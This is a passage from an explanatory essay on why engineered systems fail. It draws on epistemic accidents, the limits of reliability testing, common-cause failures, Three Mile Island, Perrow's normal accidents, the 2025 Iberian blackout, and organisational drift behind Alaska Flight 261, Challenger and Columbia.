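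Downer sees the same pattern at Fukushima. The builders designed the sea defences around a belief about the largest earthquake possible off that coast. The regulators' models were based on the same belief, so the official review could not show that it was wrong. Downer concedes that seismologists may have known this by 2011. If so, the belief was reasonable when the plant opened but not by the time of the tsunami, and the operator's failure to revisit it was an ordinary error.

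In an epistemic accident, competent people follow good practice, but the practice itself contains the mistake. An ordinary error is a departure from what competent people at the time knew they should do, such as the mix-up of units that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-supported belief may be false. This argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are, and Downer does not claim that they are common. He also offers no rule for telling them apart from negligence afterwards, which is a practical weakness because any company facing a lawsuit would want its accident to be judged epistemic.

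Downer argues that these accidents teach engineers more than normal accidents, which are freak combinations of minor faults. Investigators learn little from a normal accident because they already knew that parts such as valves sometimes stick, and the same combination may never recur. A false belief about metal fatigue applies to every similar aircraft, so another will fail in the same way unless someone corrects the belief. Investigators could not establish why a de Havilland Comet airliner fell into the Mediterranean in January 1954, and a second Comet broke up from the same cause that April. They then worked out that stress was concentrating at the corners of the square windows, and airliners have had oval windows ever since.

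However, people can learn the lesson too narrowly. After Aloha, the FAA required programmes to control corrosion and, for new designs, full-scale tests showing that widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's intended life. The FAA's list of related cases includes a Boeing 747 that broke up over the Taiwan Strait in 2002, after cracks had spread from many points along scratches under a 22-year-old repair, although Downer wrote in 2010 that nothing like Aloha had happened since. In 1998, a Delta technician working nearby happened to notice cracks in a Boeing 727. The cracks were part of a 20-inch crack that had formed when small cracks at neighbouring fasteners joined, and no compulsory inspection for it was yet in force.

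### How long a test would have to run

Even a perfectly realistic test would take too long to establish a very low probability. American regulators expect each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. By the 3/T rule described earlier, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to show this with 95% confidence.

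In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the possible shortcuts. They used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once cuts the average time to the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 cuts it to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

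Another shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at the start of the record and on fewer than one in 1,000 after programmers had removed five more bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been fixed. But each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and so takes longer to appear, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

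Running the test faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, and a computer already working near full speed cannot process them much faster in a laboratory. Even if a system with one input a minute were tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the last necessary bug would take 42 years. Littlewood and Strigini published a similar warning in the same year, and according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 now accepts that testing can hardly ever demonstrate such extreme reliability.

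Engineers therefore test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates. This assumes, as with the two fuel pumps, that the parts fail independently. Testing that assumption means waiting for the parts to fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

If a very low probability has to come from an argument, the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster X on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

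P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and there is a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The law paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For ordinary risks the correction is negligible. It might turn 10% into 10.001%.

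Ord and colleagues based the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on retractions. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones.

A calculation can fail because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. They were experts who knew the stakes and understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one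 of them died.

The weak point of the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the result to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest number to estimate. It is roughly the probability somebody would assign to the disaster without the reassuring report, so it depends on a prior, as the residual category does.

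Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, began work, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The argument did have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, and as far as anyone can tell the collider was safe.

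A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that a figure of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, because it is already close to zero. They also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should be kept, the estimated risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

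They recommend adding independent arguments. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black hole would evaporate. It then argued that one that did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that if this was also wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. However, arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together if that theory is wrong.

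### Why airliners are so reliable

One objection is that engineers cannot prove by testing that a new airliner's critical systems will run for a billion hours between failures, yet they regularly predict it and the aircraft then achieve it. The historian Edward Constant made the general point that "most of our stuff works most of the time".

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, accepts that regulators' predictions are accurate but argues that they are in effect based on how earlier aircraft performed, rather than on tests and models. Three conditions make that record useful for prediction. New airliners closely resemble old ones, and manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them. Airlines fly enormous numbers of similar aircraft, so rare faults have time to appear. Investigators study each failure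 closely, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find the wreckage, and what they learn still applies to the next model because the designs change so little.

Downer uses Concorde as a test case because its wings, alloys, speed and cruising height were all new to airlines. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period, and at Concorde's rate they would have crashed about 4,600 times. Concorde's record certainly does not show that a radically new airliner can be as safe as the old ones. But one crash is too little evidence to determine precisely how much less safe Concorde was, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million.

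Nuclear reactors meet the conditions poorly. There were about 400 in 2011, of several types, and builders had adapted even those of the same type to their sites. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, the record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability the American regulator requires. Risk analysts can fairly answer that reactors contain thousands of ordinary pumps and valves with long service records. Those records improve the reliability estimates for individual parts, but they are much less useful for estimating the chance of a rare event that affects a whole plant.

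The conditions are easier to meet for cheap, common things that can fail without much harm. Armies judge a rifle by how often it has jammed, but even that record became a less reliable guide when American troops used their rifles in the humidity of Vietnam. The saline factory could trust its pump maker's figures if thousands of customers used the same pump in similar conditions, but no other factory has the same hall, detectors and cleaning routine. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, extends his doubts to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Learning from failures of technologies like these also does much more harm. Aviation learned from hundreds of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, but no society could bear the harm of learning about nuclear war in that way.

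Even aviation can lose its advantage. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes this failure and the two fatal 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to avoidable errors. He suspects that Boeing's managers had become less willing to pay for precautions whose benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure.

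## How failures arise from interactions between parts

Engineers can test a pump, a valve or a warning light thoroughly on its own, but they can't test it alongside every other part it will work with. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An engineer who spent a minute on each, working 1,800 hours a year, would need under five years for the pairs and about 1,500 years for the groups of three.

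The count overstates the problem, because most pairs of parts never affect each other. Once analysts have drawn a fault tree, a computer can also find every set of faults in it that would cause the harm, so a probabilistic risk assessment covers many combinations. But it covers only parts that the analysts have connected. While they will draw the pipe that joins a pump to a tank, they would have had no reason to draw a link between the saline factory's cleaning fluid and its gas detectors, which shared only the air in the hall.

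### Two pumps with one weakness

Even when analysts have drawn the right parts, they can get the sum wrong by treating them as independent. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that stops the other pump too, such as a bad batch of bearings or a fitter who makes the same mistake twice. Analysts call this a common-cause failure and write the 5% share as β. If p is the chance that one pump fails, then

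P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third pump with the same weakness would lower the risk by only about 2%, although an analyst who assumed independence would expect it to fall a thousandfold.

A backup can also change how people behave. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers believed that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed, because there was a second. But the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

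### Three Mile Island

Interacting faults caused the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny later reconstructed it. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor, stopped. Backup pumps started as designed, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, and no operator noticed for eight minutes.

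Because too little heat was leaving the reactor, the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, all within about ten seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The operators misread the leak for two reasons. First, a light on the control panel went out when the control system cut the power that held the relief valve open. They took this to mean that the valve had closed, but no instrument measured its position. Second, they had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top. This normally works, but the stuck valve was at the top of that tank. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled and steam pushed water up into the tank, so the tank filled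 while the reactor was losing water.

The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could break the pipes. So when emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor, the operators cut the flow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which might have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings. At 6:22 they closed a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

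### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory from this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't see directly, often because one part serves two functions. The pressuriser, for example, controlled the pressure and was also the operators' only guide to the water level. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly because there is little slack in time, stock or capacity.

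| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mines |

Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident caused by an unexpected interaction, however well people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts and therefore interactions. Perrow also thought good management had limits, because tight coupling requires strict central control while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" dispute this.

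The theory is hard to test because Perrow did not say how to measure either dimension. Leveson and colleagues object that he offered vague definitions and a long list of examples, and that he assigned each industry a single position even though designs within an industry differ. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's complexity partly from how often it had accidents. If he did, the industries he classified cannot provide a fair test, because their accident records helped determine where he placed them.

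Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's theory predicts badly. He placed nuclear weapons and airliners in the most dangerous group, yet nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. He classed mining as loosely coupled, though it has always killed many people. The mining example is weaker than it looks, because Perrow was predicting only accidents that arise from interactions between parts, not a roof fall caused by a single broken prop. Under this defence, however, somebody has to decide which accidents count as products of interaction, and a regulator learns little from the theory about how dangerous an industry is overall.

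Leveson and colleagues agree that Perrow identified two real sources of danger, complex interactions and tight coupling. Their most useful objection is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so they have time to correct a mistake before two aircraft collide. Perrow's two dimensions are therefore more useful for examining a particular design than for predicting accidents across an industry.

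Even Three Mile Island was less of a surprise than the theory suggests. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressuriser fill and cut the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues early in 1978 that operators needed new instructions. The company had still not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, so the interaction was an unknown known, familiar to some people at the manufacturer but not to the operators in Pennsylvania. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, complained that regulators paid too little attention to small leaks and human error, which the study had found to be important.

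### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A valve stuck at Three Mile Island, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Her usual example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost on 3 December 1999.

The lander was meant to descend on its engines and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a landing. The software stored this signal. At 40 metres, it began checking for a landing signal, found the stored one and shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. It sent no data during the descent, so this is only the explanation that NASA's review board considered most probable.

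The sensors behaved as their designers expected, and the programmers had met the requirements they were given. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention this. A test of the legs might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly when engineers first ran it. After correcting the wiring, they did not repeat the part of the test in which the legs unfold.

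The written requirements could reasonably be called a faulty part, but failure rates for the sensors, the engines and the computer still could not have accounted for this accident, because none of those components failed. Redundancy would not have helped either, since a second computer running the same program would have shut off the engines at the same moment. Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties, and built a method of hazard analysis, STPA, on that distinction.

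### How failures spread through a network

In a network, a failure can spread because the remaining parts have to take over the work of the one that failed. For example, suppose ten power lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and are each carrying 80. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry exactly 100. A third failure would put 114 on each of the other seven, and they would all disconnect. If each line had started at 95, the first failure would have brought down all ten, so a fairly small increase in the normal load can turn a harmless fault into a total collapse.

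Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any one major component. The criterion does not guarantee that the grid will survive several losses at once.

Failures also spread between systems that depend on each other. *Beyond the boundaries*, by Judge and Elahi, describes a trial in which British and Irish lighthouse authorities tested what happens at sea when GPS satellite navigation fails. So many alarms sounded at once that they overwhelmed the crews, and conflicting information confused people on shore. Data networks, banks, railways and emergency services also rely on GPS, so services that their managers consider independent could all fail together. The two pumps pose the same problem, but nobody installed these services as a pair, so nobody is likely to calculate their β.

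### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, in some places for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026.

The blackout began with voltage that was too high. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

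The times and quantities below come from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the full report in detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid swings back and forth about 0.6 times a second |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing crosses the whole continental grid; operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines |
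| From 12:32:00 | Voltages start to climb; large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar plants lose 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
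| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Protective equipment in Spain disconnected the plants when it detected dangerously high voltage. But each plant had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage higher for the others. The remaining plants then had to hold the voltage down, much as the remaining lines in the ten-line example have to carry the load of those that failed.

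The first disconnection came while the voltage on the main grid still looked normal. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kV, below the usual European limit of 420 kV. According to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, the main grid's voltage was probably rising too fast for the transformer's controls to follow. This left the voltage too high on the other side, where the plants were connected. Several of the first plants to disconnect were linked to the main grid through equipment that other companies controlled, and this equipment disconnected them.

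Several precautions made matters worse. To calm the swings, operators reconnected lines, which spread the same power over more lines and raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings. They had to switch these back on by hand, and only about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32. The last defence was a scheme that cuts off customers when a shortage of generation slows the grid down. It worked as designed, but it was meant for that kind of shortage and not for high voltage, which EPRI notes can rise further when customers are cut off.

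The blackout only partly illustrates Leveson's point, because some parts did break the rules. Some plants had set their protective equipment to disconnect at lower voltages than the regulations required, and some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than they should have. Others, including the wind and solar plants, followed rules that were part of the problem. Perrow had classed power grids as linear systems, which would be hard to defend after this sequence of events.

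### Which causes people had foreseen

ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the Iberian blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). In *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the UK Energy Research Centre called the conditions challenging but said they "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The evidence on the individual causes mostly supports the Centre's view.

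For many years, Spanish rules had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025) found that most of them did not use this capability. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had noticed the gap and, according to UKERC, was waiting for regulators to approve a change. During an earlier disturbance in July 2021, high voltage had disconnected about 1,000 MW of Spanish generation. A 2024 incident in south-east Europe had such similar causes that the panel began its recommendations by amending two from the investigation of that incident.

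There were also warnings in the final week. On 22 April the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and caused some grid users to disconnect. On the night of 27 April, one of the two power stations assigned to control voltage in the south-west changed its declared availability, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. The next day the number of large generators controlling voltage was the lowest of the year. These details come from EPRI's 2026 review. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both would prefer the blame to fall on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which has the opposite interest. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed a series of circumstances that together went far beyond the N-1 criterion.

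The Jakarta Post's *Spain grid operator report warned of blackout risk from renewables* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica's parent company warned two months before the blackout that renewable plants without the technical capacity to handle disturbances could cause severe power cuts. After the blackout, the company's president, Beatriz Corredor, replied that it was merely listing potential risks, as the law required. She had a point, since the warning did not mention voltage and would have fitted many different accidents. Still, listing a risk can achieve little if a company does it only to satisfy the law.

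Nobody seems to have foreseen the whole sequence. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. Operators could not see most of the rooftop solar systems that disconnected as the voltage rose, and the panel could not explain why some of the small wind and solar plants disconnected. EPRI's 2026 review notes that high-resolution measurements were unavailable for many of the devices that disconnected early, so part of the failure may never be explained.

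Most of the individual causes were therefore unknown knowns or underappreciated risks, and only their combination was new. This supports the critics' claim that lists of risks miss combinations, but it weakens the conclusion that such accidents can't be prevented. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Red Eléctrica and the regulators could have provided that reserve to address problems they already knew about, without foreseeing how those problems would combine.

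### Interactions that a risk assessment can include

Existing risk methods already cover some interactions. Common-cause models account for shared failures without requiring anyone to name the cause. If five of every 100 recorded pump failures also stopped the neighbouring pump, then β is 5%, and that figure includes causes nobody had thought of beforehand. β does what the "other" category was meant to do, but it is estimated from real data. This works because industry has long records of similar pumps installed side by side. Analysts have no such records for a new design, or for dissimilar things that nobody regards as a pair.

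A dynamic simulation models an accident moment by moment as the plant's physics, equipment, software and operators affect one another, whereas in an ordinary event tree analysts fix the order of events in advance. Analysts run the simulation many times with different faults and timings. A simulated operator at Three Mile Island who watched the pressuriser and followed the training would have cut the emergency water, so analysts could have discovered that path without thinking of it first. Garrick said in 2018 that researchers had worried for decades that ordinary assessments represent such interactions poorly. He expected simulation to help, although nobody had yet tested the new tools in an industrial setting.

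A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of the connections its builders included, but it cannot add a connection they left out or correct a setting they got wrong. ENTSO-E's panel could simulate the Iberian cascade because it had spent months collecting data on what the plants had done. Before the blackout, Red Eléctrica had assumed in its daily calculations that all generators would meet their obligations, but some did not, and it could see little of what the rooftop systems were doing. Given those assumptions, even an excellent simulator might well have shown the grid running that day without a blackout.

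## How the pursuit of efficiency removes protection against surprises

A larger reserve of equipment for controlling voltage could have prevented the Iberian blackout. Such reserves also protect against problems nobody has listed, but they cost money every year and in most years aren't needed. Organisations can lose this protection when analysts leave part of its benefit out of their calculations, when managers gradually use it up, or when designers fit a system so closely to the disturbances they expect that any others do far more damage.

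### What a cost-benefit test leaves out

Suppose the owners of a chemical plant have listed one serious accident, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and a cost of $10 billion. The accident's expected cost is $1 million a year. An engineer proposes a strong building around the whole process, which would cost $2 million a year and halve the expected cost of the accident. The owners reject it because they calculate that it would save only $0.5 million a year.

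Now suppose the plant also has unlisted risks that add up to $4 million a year, four times the listed one. The building contains chemicals however they escape, so it halves these losses too. It saves $2.5 million a year in total, and the owners should have bought it.

The omission also favours narrow safeguards over general ones. A valve that completely prevents the listed accident but does nothing else might cost $0.8 million a year.

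| | Yearly cost | Saving the owners calculate | Saving with unlisted risks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special valve | $0.8 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Strong building | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

Owners who could afford only one would choose the valve and gain $0.2 million a year, even though the building would have gained them $0.5 million.

The result depends on the size of the unlisted risks. If they were only as large as the listed one, the building would save $1 million and the owners would be right to reject it. The building becomes worthwhile when the unlisted risks are more than three times as large as the listed one, provided it works as well against them as against the listed accident. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would let the owners include these risks, but someone would still have to estimate how large they are and how much the building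 would reduce them.

Public agencies use similar tests. *Resilience science, policy and investment for civil infrastructure* (Bostick, Connelly and colleagues, 2018) calls for American agencies to change cost-benefit analyses in which the main benefit is "quantified risk reduction". Bostick had led the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's flood defences. *Lack of Resilience in Transportation Networks* (2019) also criticises cost-benefit analysis of transport projects for covering only observable and predictable events.

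### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

Organisations can also lose protection they have already paid for. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how this happens without anyone deciding to accept more danger. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

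People constantly try small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules. These changes add up in one direction because managers encourage those that save money and workers prefer those that save effort. Both pressures move the work away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload, and towards the boundary of unsafe performance. Safety campaigns push it back, but only for as long as they continue.

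Managers can see a loss in the accounts, and workers know when they are tired, but neither can easily tell how close they are to an accident. In a system with several layers of defence, one layer can fail without any visible effect because the others still work. Whether one department can safely add a danger also depends on what other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks had come aboard overloaded, and the ferry had carried too many passengers. Managers had moved it to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put its crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how the decisions combined.

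In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker traces a similar drift in the maintenance of one aircraft part. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard, after the screw mechanism that tilted its horizontal tail failed. The thread of a nut in the mechanism had worn away for lack of grease. The manufacturer, Douglas, had originally advised airlines to grease the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours.

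| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| 1960s (Douglas's advice) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

The last figure is the number of hours an Alaska Airlines aircraft typically flew in eight months, because by then the rule set a limit only in months. The interval between wear checks also grew, from the 3,600 hours Douglas recommended to about 9,550. At the aircraft's last check, in 1997, mechanics found the wear exactly at the permitted limit. They measured again, found less wear and released the aircraft without replacing anything. Nobody had to record these measurements, so nobody could see how fast the thread was wearing.

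Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in what people learn from their decisions. An airline knows at once how much it saves by greasing less often, but it can't measure how much safety it has given up. The saline factory's managers faced the same problem when they reduced their stock. If stoppages of more than a week happen once in twenty years, a factory that cuts its stock from three weeks' supply to one has a 95% chance of getting through the next year without a shortage. The managers would probably conclude that the cut was safe and reduce the stock again.

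Investigators of Flight 261 also found no sign that mechanics had properly greased the screw at the last scheduled time. That would have been a lapse under any schedule, but missing one greasing would have left the screw dry for about 700 hours under the old schedule and more than 5,000 hours under the schedule used in 2000. The shorter interval had protected the aircraft against careless work as well as normal wear, although nobody had listed that as a benefit.

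It is harder to say how often drift causes accidents. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described. The simulation has the pressures he proposed built into it, so it shows that his explanation is consistent but does not show how common such drift is. Accident investigators also look mainly at organisations that had accidents, so they can miss the many airlines that safely extend a maintenance interval because experience shows that a part lasts longer than its designers expected. A fair test would compare organisations that relaxed their precautions with others that did not, whether or not they later had an accident.

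### Challenger

The two Space Shuttle accidents show drift in more detail. In 1973, NASA chose Thiokol to build the Shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but the company offered the lowest cost per flight, and officials thought its technical weaknesses were easy to correct.

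Each booster joint relied on the pair of rubber O-rings described earlier. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that ignition pressure would squeeze the joint shut. When they filled a rocket case with high-pressure water in 1977, the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. The engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble and planned no further tests of the opening. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two more warnings, which his superior signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

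Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Managers did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the second ring as a backup once the pressure in the rocket reached 40% of its expected maximum, but the flights continued. As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol increased the damage they considered acceptable. A memo to Thiokol's management, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, warned that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it looked for a solution.

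NASA was also trying to launch more often. The faster schedule cut into crews' training, left the Shuttle short of spare parts and focused attention on immediate problems. Before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its managers withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

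The Shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence that it was safe. It had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, and by the 3/T rule that record rules out only a loss rate above about one in eight. None of those earlier launches had taken place in such cold weather.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and completed 87 more missions. But over the decade before the next accident, the Shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). NASA still wanted to build a space station, so it tried to do more with less money. It cut the Shuttle's workforce and handed work, including some safety oversight, to contractors. It also promised to complete the core of the station by February 2004, and every delayed Shuttle flight put that date at risk. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik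 (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, note that NASA was being judged against 211 performance targets.

Foam insulation broke off the Shuttle's external fuel tank during flights. The board's chapter *Decision Making at NASA* explains that the original engineers considered this dangerous because parts of the Shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark. Another chapter, *History As Cause*, reports that the foam ramp on the left side of the tank's front attachment still shed pieces on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Shuttle returned safely each time. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* describes how schedule pressure made managers increasingly willing to accept parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded.

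In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the same ramp 81.7 seconds after launch, hit Columbia's left wing and made a hole in its heat shield. Managers classified the strike as a maintenance problem to deal with after landing, and the engineers who were most worried struggled to be heard. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Sixteen months earlier, a NASA official had testified that the Shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

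Even ten safe returns after foam loss would have been weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, they would rule out only a risk of disaster greater than about one in four per foam loss. The managers treated each safe return as proof that foam was harmless, when the return might equally have been luck.

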